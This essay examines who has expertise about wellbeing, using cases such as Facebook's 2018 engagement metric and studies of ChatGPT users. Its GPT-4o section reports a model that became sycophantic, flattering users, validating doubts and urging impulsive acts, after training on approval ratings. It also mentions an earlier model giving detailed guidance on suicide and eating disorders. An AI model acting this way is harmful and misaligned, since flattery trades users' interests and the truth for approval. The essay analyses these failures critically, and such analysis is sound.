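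According to Ballantyne, a person can cross fields responsibly if she learns the other field properly or limits herself to the part of the question that her own field can answer. He would let her make a conditional claim, for example that a certain design will reduce loneliness if psychologists are right about loneliness. She can also work with people from the other field and let them test her conclusions. That helps only if she picks colleagues who represent their field fairly, so she still faces Goldman's problem of choosing experts.

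Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient in one respect, arguing that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they also require a trespasser to know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. This seems a good practical sign to look for. An executive with views on loneliness should at least be able to say which researchers would disagree with her, and why.

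*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, raises a different objection by questioning who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. No discipline owns wellbeing, and a profession could exclude correct critics by accusing them of trespassing. A record of correct predictions is a fairer test than membership in a profession, because membership is neither necessary nor sufficient for having such a record.

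### Contributing to a field and conversing in it

*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), gives another reason not to rely on membership. It distinguishes contributory expertise, which is knowing enough to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which is knowing enough to hold an interesting conversation with its members. Collins himself gained interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics. According to American Scientist's review of a later book by the two men, he learned to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he couldn't do the experiments or work through the mathematics.

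Their best example of contributory expertise without qualifications comes from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England. In 1986, radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills where the farmers grazed their sheep. The farmers knew how the sheep lived and how rainwater moved across the hills, and they had farmed for decades near the Sellafield nuclear plant. In some respects they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice.

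Collins and Evans conclude from this that two groups can combine what they know even if just one of them learns to converse in the other's field. The scientists needed to understand the farmers, who didn't have to become radiation scientists themselves. By the same reasoning, a product team needn't run its own trials of loneliness treatments, as long as somebody on it can follow a psychologist's answer and ask a sensible next question. But people can easily mistake fluent conversation for expertise. A manager who has learned the vocabulary of attachment and flourishing may be well placed to commission research but unable to predict its results.

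Collins and Evans don't count experience alone as expertise either. A person can have vast experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it, because anybody could do it at the first attempt. They reserve the term for specialist abilities that only a small group has. Everyone has lived a life, so doing so doesn't make someone an expert on lives in general. Someone who has spent years caring for a depressed relative, or living alone after a bereavement, is closer to the sheep farmers, and may know things about loneliness that a researcher would have to learn from them.

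Collins and Evans give scientists no more weight than the rest of the public on questions outside their own specialisms. They make a partial exception for what they call referred expertise. The manager of a large physics project may not be able to do the work of every team, but she understands what it involves because she has done similar work. A former clinician who runs a chatbot's safety team might have something like this. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about which fields deserve a hearing, so we can use their categories to sort people within psychology or economics, but not to decide whether to consult a life coach.

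### Moral expertise

These tests work best for claims about facts. Someone who advises a company on how much warmth its chatbot should give up for the sake of users' friendships is also making a value judgement. To be an expert on that, she would need something like moral expertise, that is, reliably better judgement than most people about what is good or right.

Peter Singer argued in an article, *Moral Experts* (1972), that some people have moral expertise. He was answering philosophers such as C. D. Broad, who had written that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong and that it is not their job to tell people what to do. Singer replied that deciding what to do is difficult even for someone who means well, because she has to gather the facts, work out which of them matter, apply her moral views to them and guard against favouring herself.

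He thought moral philosophers have three advantages in answering moral questions. Their training makes them better than most people at noticing when a conclusion doesn't follow. They understand moral concepts and how moral arguments work. And they can think about moral questions full time, which most people can't. He therefore thought it would be surprising if they didn't reach sound conclusions more often than others. The main attraction of his argument is that it doesn't depend on any mysterious moral insight, but it does require philosophers to get the facts right. On wellbeing, that means learning a good deal of psychology or working with someone who knows it.

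David Archard argues against deferring to philosophers in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). He rejects several familiar objections to moral expertise, including the objection that philosophers disagree too much. He argues instead that even a highly developed moral theory ultimately rests on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already understand and live by, so philosophers can't claim to know the foundations better. Archard allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise in developing those precepts into a full set of judgements. He thinks they still shouldn't want other people to defer to them, for reasons of autonomy and democracy, which concern the right to decide more than the ability to judge.

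Archard's main argument probably proves less than his title suggests. A grammarian relies on what native speakers find acceptable, yet she knows things about their language that most of them don't. But his argument does correctly place the burden of proof on philosophers who contradict what most people believe. A philosopher who tells a company that friendship has no value in itself needs a very good argument before anyone builds a chatbot based on her conclusion.

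Nobody has an agreed record of success in ethics, which is a harder problem for the executive. Everyone can see who was right about Goldman's eclipse when it arrives, but no event will show whether companionship from a machine is worth less than companionship from a friend. If she picks the philosopher whose past verdicts seem correct to her, she is using her own moral judgement to choose the expert who is supposed to improve on it. History doesn't provide an independent check either, because we admire the people who condemned slavery early because we now agree with them, and someone who disagreed would judge them differently.

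Archard doesn't accept that this shows there are no moral experts. He is right that there could be experts whom nobody can identify, but they would be of little use to a company looking for advice.

Defenders of philosophers can reply that philosophers might be good at spotting bad arguments without being good at reaching the right verdict. For example, someone might argue that a chatbot must be good for its users because they come back every night. This assumes that people return only to things that are good for them, but smokers return to cigarettes. A lay person might not notice the assumption, but she can see the flaw once a philosopher points it out. Others can therefore check philosophers' record at spotting bad arguments.

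The final verdict about wellbeing, however, depends on the argument's premises as well as on whether each step follows. Two philosophers who reason without mistakes can still disagree if one starts from hedonism and the other from an objective list theory. Refuting a bad argument for a conclusion also doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

Singer could answer that someone who makes fewer mistakes should still be right more often, and other things being equal, that seems correct. But careful reasoning from a false premise can lead a philosopher to a conclusion that a less rigorous person would have rejected as absurd. People who are good at finding flaws can also easily end up looking for them mainly in arguments they dislike. The best-supported claim is that moral philosophers are experts in Goldman's weaker sense. They know the arguments about what is good for people, and the main objections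 to each, better than almost anyone else. A company therefore has good reason to ask them to criticise its reasoning, but less reason to adopt their conclusions on trust.

### A checklist

Anyone who has to assess a claim to expertise about wellbeing can ask five questions:

1. Domain: what exactly does this person claim to know, and has she worked on that question or only on a neighbouring one? Skill at keeping users satisfied this week is not skill at predicting how they will feel next year.
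2. Track record: has she made predictions that an outsider could check later, and how often was she wrong? A list of successes without the failures tells us very little.
3. Feedback: if she relies on experience, did she find out promptly and clearly when she had misjudged someone? If she relies on a study, how long did it follow people, and what happened to those who dropped out?
4. Independence from interest: would a different answer cost her money, status or a job? If other experts agree with her, do they have evidence of their own and different paymasters?
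5. Facts or values: which parts of her claim could evidence settle, and which depend on a view of what makes a life go well? On the value judgements, ask for her reasons and for the best objection to them, since no record of past success can vouch for her there.

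## What AI developers know about wellbeing

AI developers can answer some of these questions well because they know what their systems can do, and few psychologists know this. A psychologist might want a chatbot to detect when someone has started to depend on it. An engineer can tell her whether the model has access to last week's conversations and how often it would raise a false alarm. Someone without that knowledge could easily write a rule that no system could follow.

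AI developers also see the behaviour of far more people than any clinic does. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), points out that this would be 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A clinician might meet a few of these people but couldn't work out how common such problems are among users. These are OpenAI's own estimates, though, and they count possible signs rather than diagnoses.

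Companies can run experiments cheaply. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. If the groups are large, a difference between them probably comes from the product rather than from who is in each group. Academic psychologists usually have to recruit their own participants, and they can't change a company's chatbot if they find a fault, whereas its developer can sometimes do so within days.

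Developers can hire or consult people with expertise they lack. Safety researchers at OpenAI worked with a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the company later set up a council of outside experts on mental health. An engineer working with a clinician may well make better decisions than a clinician who has never seen how the product works.

Developers are therefore well placed to learn about wellbeing, but they still have to look for evidence of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Although the company had the conversations on its own systems, one of its first warnings came from puzzling emails in which people told its chief executive that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever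 had.

### OpenAI's studies of its own users

By then, OpenAI had made one serious attempt to study how ChatGPT affects its users' wellbeing. In late 2024 it ran two studies with researchers from the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both. The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because it expected real-time speech to affect people's feelings more than text does.

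In the first study, the team compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice feature on at least one day. It followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months. To protect users' privacy, the team used a language model to classify the conversations without anyone reading them. The classifications were based on set questions, such as whether ChatGPT had used a pet name or whether the user seemed lonely. There were roughly 36 million classifications across more than 3 million conversations. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group of power users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

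The team also received 4,076 replies to a survey of both groups. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than meeting people face to face, though only a minority of either group did. Power users were also a little more upset when its voice or personality changed. People chose whether to answer, so the replies may not represent users in general. The survey also appeared only on the website, although OpenAI had first offered the voice feature only on phones.

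The second study was a randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports in detail. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the person liked). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

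Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects from the versions of ChatGPT or the topics they had assigned. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes whichever group they were in. The team's guess about voice was apparently wrong, but the team deserves some credit for testing it and publishing the result.

Phang and colleagues give a more favorable account of the voice versions, which were associated with better wellbeing once the team adjusted for how long people had used them. But the researchers assigned only the voice at random, not the hours of use. If an engaging voice keeps people talking longer, and longer use is bad for them, a comparison at equal hours leaves out part of the voice's effect. Comparing the assigned groups without adjusting for hours is safer, but it still can't rule out a small effect, since each version had only about 327 users.

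The trial doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because lonely people may use the chatbot more often. Participants who were lonelier at the start did tend to have worse outcomes at the end. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the average participant would have been better off without it.

In a later study with a better comparison, psychologists outside the industry randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student felt less lonely, and the chatbot had worked no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The lead author had thought the chatbot might help as much as a fellow student. Running the experiment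 mattered in both cases, because specialists in loneliness can also guess wrong about chatbots.

None of this research tested the advice in OpenAI's own worked example. To test it, researchers would have to give some lonely users a chatbot that encourages them to ring their friends and others a chatbot that doesn't. They would probably also want to measure more than the OpenAI trial did, because loneliness and dependence are only rough guides to people's moods or to whether they are getting what they want. OpenAI's researchers learned more about their users from these studies, but not enough to say with confidence what is good for them.

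### Facebook's change of metric

Facebook had plenty of data and many researchers when it decided in 2018 to reward "meaningful social interactions". The change shows what can happen to a plausible idea about wellbeing when a company builds it into a product. Facebook gave a respectable reason for the change, citing research on the benefits of contact with friends.

Internal documents show that Facebook had another motive. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN report by Metz, describes charts from late 2017 showing that people were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. Facebook wanted to reverse the decline quickly. Its staff may have sincerely believed that more interaction would be good for users, but because it would also be good for Facebook, they had little reason to question that belief.

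The company had to turn "meaningful" into numbers, and gave itself little more than a month to do so. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found it meaningful to give and receive. It combined the answers with data on users' behaviour, and arrived at these points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
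| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least about five different words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Suppose a friend's holiday photo gets 80 likes from people who know her. Their likes count in full, so the photo earns 80 points. Under a news story, ten strangers each write an insulting sentence about another commenter's politics. Their comments earn 10 × 30 × 0.3, or 90 points. The quarrel scores higher because the formula accounts for a comment's length and who wrote it, but not whether it was kind or whether anyone was glad to read it.

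The survey did improve the formula in some respects. People told Facebook that who they interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction, which supports the discount for strangers. But Facebook also drew on experiments in which it gave some users' posts more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those users would write. Although the finished score's name suggested that it measured only what people find meaningful, it also included this evidence about what keeps them posting.

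Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook's research looked quite limited, because the document mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments. Facebook's spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of research had led to the metric, and that the company had tested it three times on some users before launch. She also said the metric had not been a "sea change", because Facebook already took likes, comments and shares into account.

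The change worked by the company's usual measures. According to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz cites, it had increased interactions, daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at News Feed, each user's main list of posts. The increase in time spent is awkward because Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, had said at the launch that Facebook was slightly overvaluing that measure.

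In autumn 2018 the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example, according to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), reporting in the Wall Street Journal, was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It received 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals got little attention. Facebook's own researchers looked into this in November and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. In a memo, they warned that some publishers would maximise profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing.

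In April 2019 another internal note recorded complaints from political parties in Europe. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have an interest in blaming someone else for their attack adverts, but it's unusual for several of them to complain that a company rewards them for running such adverts.

It is harder to say how much of the hostility the formula caused. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes the company's reply, including its claim that engaging with friends and family on Facebook is better for people's wellbeing than the alternative. Nieman Lab reported in 2019 that angry reactions and stories about abortion, religion and guns did very well after the change, but said such material might have risen anyway. According to The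 Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Facebook had counted an emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, so the 2018 formula didn't introduce that weight.

The documents also don't show that users' lives got worse, since the internal findings that Metz describes concern clicks, comments and political posts. They do show that the score no longer reliably measured what it was meant to measure. Publishers and parties learned to provoke long comments, and after that a high score was no longer much evidence that friends were having a nice time. A proxy metric can track the outcome that matters quite well until people start aiming at the metric, a tendency called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

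A lack of expertise explains some of this. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change, pointed out to Metz that people in Myanmar treat Facebook more as a news service than as a way to see friends. A team that knew this would have been less likely to apply one idea of meaningful interaction everywhere. But Facebook's researchers identified the problem with negative comments within a year, so ignorance can't explain why it continued.

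Commercial interest probably explains more. When Facebook found in April 2018 that the metric was reducing its number of daily users on Android phones in India, its remedy was to rely less on the metric and recommend more videos. By the end of September it was doing something similar in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that the metric was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", which suggests that the team had wanted it to increase sessions. The angry emoji, by contrast, kept a value above zero until late 2020. Before reducing it to zero, staff asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

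### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a written standard as well as a metric, which makes its failure in April 2025 more puzzling. An update that month to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. When someone jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

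In training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen without anyone choosing flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the users' ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

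OpenAI then tested the new version. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the version in an A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, add that people were more likely to come back to this version every day. By then OpenAI's product team had made users' return rate an important measure of success.

Staff also tried the model by hand, in what the company calls a vibe check, and some said it felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in this testing, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. Either way, managers gave the numbers more weight than the testers' doubts.

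OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI responded quickly, but the restored version, from March, was not very frank either, since Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

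OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That seems right, but the way the company tested the model made things worse. Its A/B tests also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. So OpenAI trained the model partly to win people's approval and then took their approval as a sign that the training had gone well. These tests were always likely to agree with the training signal, whereas a test of whether the answers were honest, or of whether users still valued them a month later, could have contradicted it.

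Ignorance is a poor excuse, because some people at OpenAI knew about the danger. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Phang and colleagues, in a paper published the same month as the update, warn that a chatbot may use sycophancy to raise its ratings from users. OpenAI admits that it had researchers working on emotional reliance but had not yet made their work part of its process for approving a release.

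An earlier case involved Replika, a companion app that was using OpenAI's technology in 2020. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought it risky, but other employees argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. She later told the New York Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". People who gave warnings can look wiser in hindsight, and we hear little from those whose warnings came to nothing. But Krueger had some evidence for her concern. She had tested how the model answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance.

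After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the A/B tests look good, which addresses what went wrong in April. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is an improvement too, but on any theory of wellbeing other than the desire theory, a person can be satisfied for years with something that does her no good.

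Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defends tracking whether people return, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but people also came back to the flattering version, so OpenAI can't tell from this figure whether people return because ChatGPT is useful or because it flatters them.

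OpenAI noticed the flattery in two days, but it could take longer to notice something subtler. Users could see the fault in a single reply, and many complained. Someone who gradually stops seeing her friends may have no complaint, and her thumbs-up clicks will look the same as everyone else's. Developers get quick, clear feedback on whether people like a reply, but slow, unclear feedback on whether it was good for them. Given Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, we should expect developers to be much better at judging the first than the second.

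### Do developers see AI as the public does?

Another common concern is that AI developers are unlike the people they build for. Even a knowledgeable enthusiast might overlook what worries other people. Several surveys compare AI specialists with the public, though none deals mainly with wellbeing.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, reports the largest survey. It analyses answers that 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries gave in the summer of 2024, and compares some of them with a 2023 survey of the British public. The AI researchers were much more optimistic than the public. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public, and fewer than 1% said that AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36%.

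The two groups agreed more about what could go wrong. Both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of a list of possible harms. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while the researchers chose reduced social interaction, so the researchers seem, if anything, more worried than the public about the lonely user's problem. Asked what one thing worried them most, only 3% of the researchers wrote about threats to human existence, which get a good deal of attention in public debate.

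About 77% of these researchers worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% included people in government as well as industry, so they only partly represent the people who decide how ChatGPT behaves. The team emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only about 4% of those invited were included in the analysis, and they may have been unusually interested in AI's effects on society. The comparison is also between researchers from around the world and the British public, although the team found no substantial differences between the British researchers it surveyed and the rest.

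A 2025 Pew Research Center report found a similar gap in the United States. Of the 1,013 AI experts surveyed, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the more than 5,000 adults surveyed from the general public. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups nevertheless wanted more regulation.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, criticise Pew for surveying only Americans and for using a standing panel of respondents. The first criticism is fair, but the second is odd, because Pew recruits its panel of the public at random. Loakman and Lin found their own respondents through university email lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people swap surveys. Their sample was 76 practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public. Because it is small and self-selected, their percentages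 describe little beyond the respondents themselves.

Developers have money at stake in whether companies can train models on copyrighted material without explicit consent. Of the 76 practitioners surveyed, 31% thought companies should be free to do this, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since people who build products faster may earn more or win promotion. That could explain the difference, but 31% is only about two dozen practitioners, and 64% of the group opposed the idea.

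Differences in optimism could affect wellbeing by changing how much evidence of harm people require before they act. Someone who expects AI companions to do a lot of good will regard a needless change to one as a serious loss, so she may want stronger evidence of harm than a pessimist would. This is a reason to ask a company, before the results arrive, what evidence would make it change a product.

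Some critics trace the difference back to how engineers are educated. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges. She found that they cared less about things like their ethical responsibilities and the consequences of technology at the end of their degrees than at the beginning. How much they cared also depended on what their programmes emphasised, so she thought that better teaching could help. But these students started college in 2003, and it would take new research to show whether the people who now train chatbots are like them. Even if they are, how much they care about public welfare doesn't show how much they know about it.

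Another claim, that the staff of AI companies lean utilitarian, is still an opinion without evidence, and none of these surveys was designed to test it. Good evidence would come from comparing their moral views with those of similar professionals elsewhere. The companies' habit of maximising numbers doesn't settle the matter, because a team can maximise clicks without caring about happiness. Their published rules don't look especially utilitarian either. OpenAI protects a user's ties to other people without first calculating how much pleasure they bring her, and Anthropic asks what she would endorse on reflection.

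If the claim were true, we would learn something about how developers might trade one person's good against another's, but it wouldn't show that they misjudge what is good for either person. Unusual views aren't generally a sign of incompetence. A surgeon may fear an operation less than her patients do because she knows how often it succeeds, because she enjoys operating, or because she is paid for it. Her results might reveal which reason applies, but asking her patients how they feel won't. A more useful survey would describe a trial like the one with the 296 students to AI developers, psychologists and members of the public before anyone had seen the results, and ask each to predict who would feel less lonely.

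## What wellbeing researchers can add

Psychologists and economists who study wellbeing have the advantage of decades spent learning how to ask people how their lives are going and how far to trust the answers. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot helps lonely users can use their questions without first settling which theory of wellbeing is true.

### Measuring a life

Researchers mostly measure life satisfaction, mood and a sense of purpose. They often measure life satisfaction with a single question. In the Cantril ladder, for example, people imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and say which rung they are on. To measure purpose, the UK's statistics office asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how worthwhile they find the things they do in their lives.

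Mood is harder to measure because it changes from hour to hour. Some researchers use phone prompts to ask people at random moments how they feel. Others ask people to divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. The researchers then calculate net affect by subtracting ratings of bad feelings from ratings of good ones and averaging the result over the day, giving longer episodes more weight.

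Suppose the lonely user chats with a chatbot for three hours and feels 3 points better than neutral throughout. If she had instead travelled for an hour, feeling 1 point worse than neutral, and then spent two hours with a friend, feeling 4 points better than neutral, her average would have been (−1 + 4 + 4)/3, or about 2.3. Her net affect for that evening is higher with the chatbot, but her life satisfaction a year later might be higher if she had seen the friend. A company that measures only net affect or only life satisfaction could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

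None of these measures is very precise for one person. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, questioned 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for net affect. A correlation of 1 would mean that the women's relative positions had not changed. Some of their lives had presumably changed in those two weeks, but much of the difference between the two sets of answers must be noise.

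Noise matters much less in large groups. Suppose life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and 40% of their variance is noise. Noise alone will typically move one person's score by nearly 2 points between two surveys, so if a user's score drops from 7 to 6 after a month with a chatbot, the company has learned almost nothing about her. But if the company randomly splits 2,000 people between two versions of the chatbot, the standard error of the difference between the groups is only about 0.09 points, so the company would have a good chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a point.

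Answers also depend on what people have just been thinking about. Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives noticeably lower when Gallup's interviewers had just asked them about politics. A company that asks about life satisfaction at the end of a pleasant chat may get ratings that are too high. Lucas and Lawless (2013) found no reliable effect of weather on the answers of more than a million Americans, although an experiment published in 1983 had suggested that people report more satisfying lives on sunny days.

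Several findings hold across many datasets and methods. People with good relationships and good health report better lives in most places where researchers have asked. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost income can explain, and a 15-year German study found that, on average, people's satisfaction had not fully recovered even after they found work again.

Wellbeing researchers can also correct their own findings. In 2010, Kahneman and Deaton reported that beyond a certain point, a higher income stops improving people's emotional wellbeing. Matthew Killingsworth, who prompted people through their phones and used a finer scale, later found that happiness kept rising with income. In 2023 he and Kahneman published a joint reanalysis, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They concluded that happiness levels off only among the least happy people, and that the 2010 questions had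 been too coarse to distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

The evidence on relationships makes OpenAI's rule a sensible first guess for lonely users. But most of that evidence consists of averages and associations, and cheerful people probably make friends more easily, which could explain part of the link. The evidence also concerns having friends, so it doesn't show whether lonely people benefit when a chatbot tells them to call one.

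### Asking people what they would trade

A company with good measures of wellbeing still has to decide how much weight to give each one. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball have worked on this problem for more than a decade. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), they and Nichole Szembrot proposed that researchers could get the weights from people's own choices.

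They start from the assumption that how well off someone is depends on many aspects of her life, such as her health, her freedom and her family's happiness. For small changes, the total effect is roughly the change in each aspect multiplied by that aspect's weight, all added together:

change in wellbeing ≈ (weight₁ × change₁) + (weight₂ × change₂) + …

The economists call these weights relative marginal utilities, meaning how much a small improvement in one aspect is worth compared with a small improvement in another. To estimate the weights, they compiled a list of 136 aspects from the writings of psychologists, philosophers and economists. They then showed about 4,600 Americans pairs of options that differed in a few aspects, and asked which they would prefer. Someone might have to choose between slightly better health and slightly more financial security. The economists used a statistical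 model to find the weights that best account for everybody's answers.

Researchers could apply the method to the two invented assistants, where the company had to choose a weight w for satisfaction and 1 − w for social contact. A researcher might offer a user either 10 extra points of satisfaction or 15 of contact. If she takes the contact, then 15(1 − w) is greater than 10w, so her w is below 0.6. Next the researcher offers 10 points of satisfaction or 5 of contact. If she takes the satisfaction, her w is above one third. A few more questions would narrow the range further, although real answers are less consistent and researchers need many of them.

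Happiness and life satisfaction received high weights in the 2014 study, but so did family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values. A company that maximised reported happiness alone would therefore neglect things that people say they would give up some happiness for.

The method has at least two technical weaknesses. Aspects overlap, so a respondent who values health partly because it would make her happier may count the same benefit twice. The weights also apply only to small changes. Someone with many friends might gladly swap an evening with one of them for a better chatbot, but we can infer little from that about what she would accept in exchange for losing them all.

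The choices are also hypothetical, but the same group has studied real ones. In another 2014 paper, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones reported a survey of 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students also said how happy and how satisfied with life they expected to be at each one. The trade-offs implied by their rankings, such as between prestige and other features of a job, differed substantially from those implied by their expected happiness. Their expected life satisfaction matched the rankings more closely.

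A desire theorist would take the rankings as the better guide, and a hedonist would say the students were choosing badly. A company can use the economists' method to learn what trade-offs its users would make, which is far better than relying on a manager's guess, but the method can't show which theorist is right.

### Forecasting life satisfaction

People who can measure wellbeing well may not be able to predict it. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested this directly in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. It gave teams of social scientists monthly American data from January 2017 to March 2020 on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, positive and negative mood, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast measures of their choice for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Six months in, a second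 tournament let teams revise their forecasts using newer data, and newcomers brought the total to 120 teams.

The organisers compared the scientists with 802 members of the public who had received the same data, and with three simple statistical methods. One method used the historical average, another extended a straight line, and the third, a random walk, added changes like those seen in the past to the latest value. To compare errors across measures, the organisers divided each forecaster's average error by the average month-to-month change in the earlier data, so a lower score was better. If life satisfaction usually moved by 0.1 points a month and a team was wrong by 0.3 points on average, the team would score 3.

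Across all 12 measures, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. In the first tournament, they beat all three simple methods on only one measure, people's stated bias about gender and careers. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, all measuring racial or gender bias.

Life satisfaction was the only measure for which the Forecasting Collaborative found substantial evidence that scientists beat the public, and the gap was large. The scientists still did not beat all three simple methods on it in either tournament, though in the second they did better than the average of the three.

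This record is disappointing, though the circumstances were hard. The first tournament covered the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the teams tended to assume that things would stay close to recent levels. The organisers also estimated life satisfaction from Twitter posts, so a forecaster who was right about how Americans felt could still have been wrong about the data.

About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament they did not forecast significantly better than the public, while teams that used past data did. Teams whose members had published on a topic did slightly better on it, and simple models beat complicated ones. The experts' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so an executive who wants a forecast should ask to see the data behind it.

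A researcher on the project cautioned in PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* that such failures don't make psychology unimportant for policy. That is fair, because predicting a national average differs from predicting the effect of a product change. A doctor may know from trials that a drug works without being able to forecast next year's death rate. But researchers have run very few trials of companion chatbots.

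### What 26 researchers thought of AI

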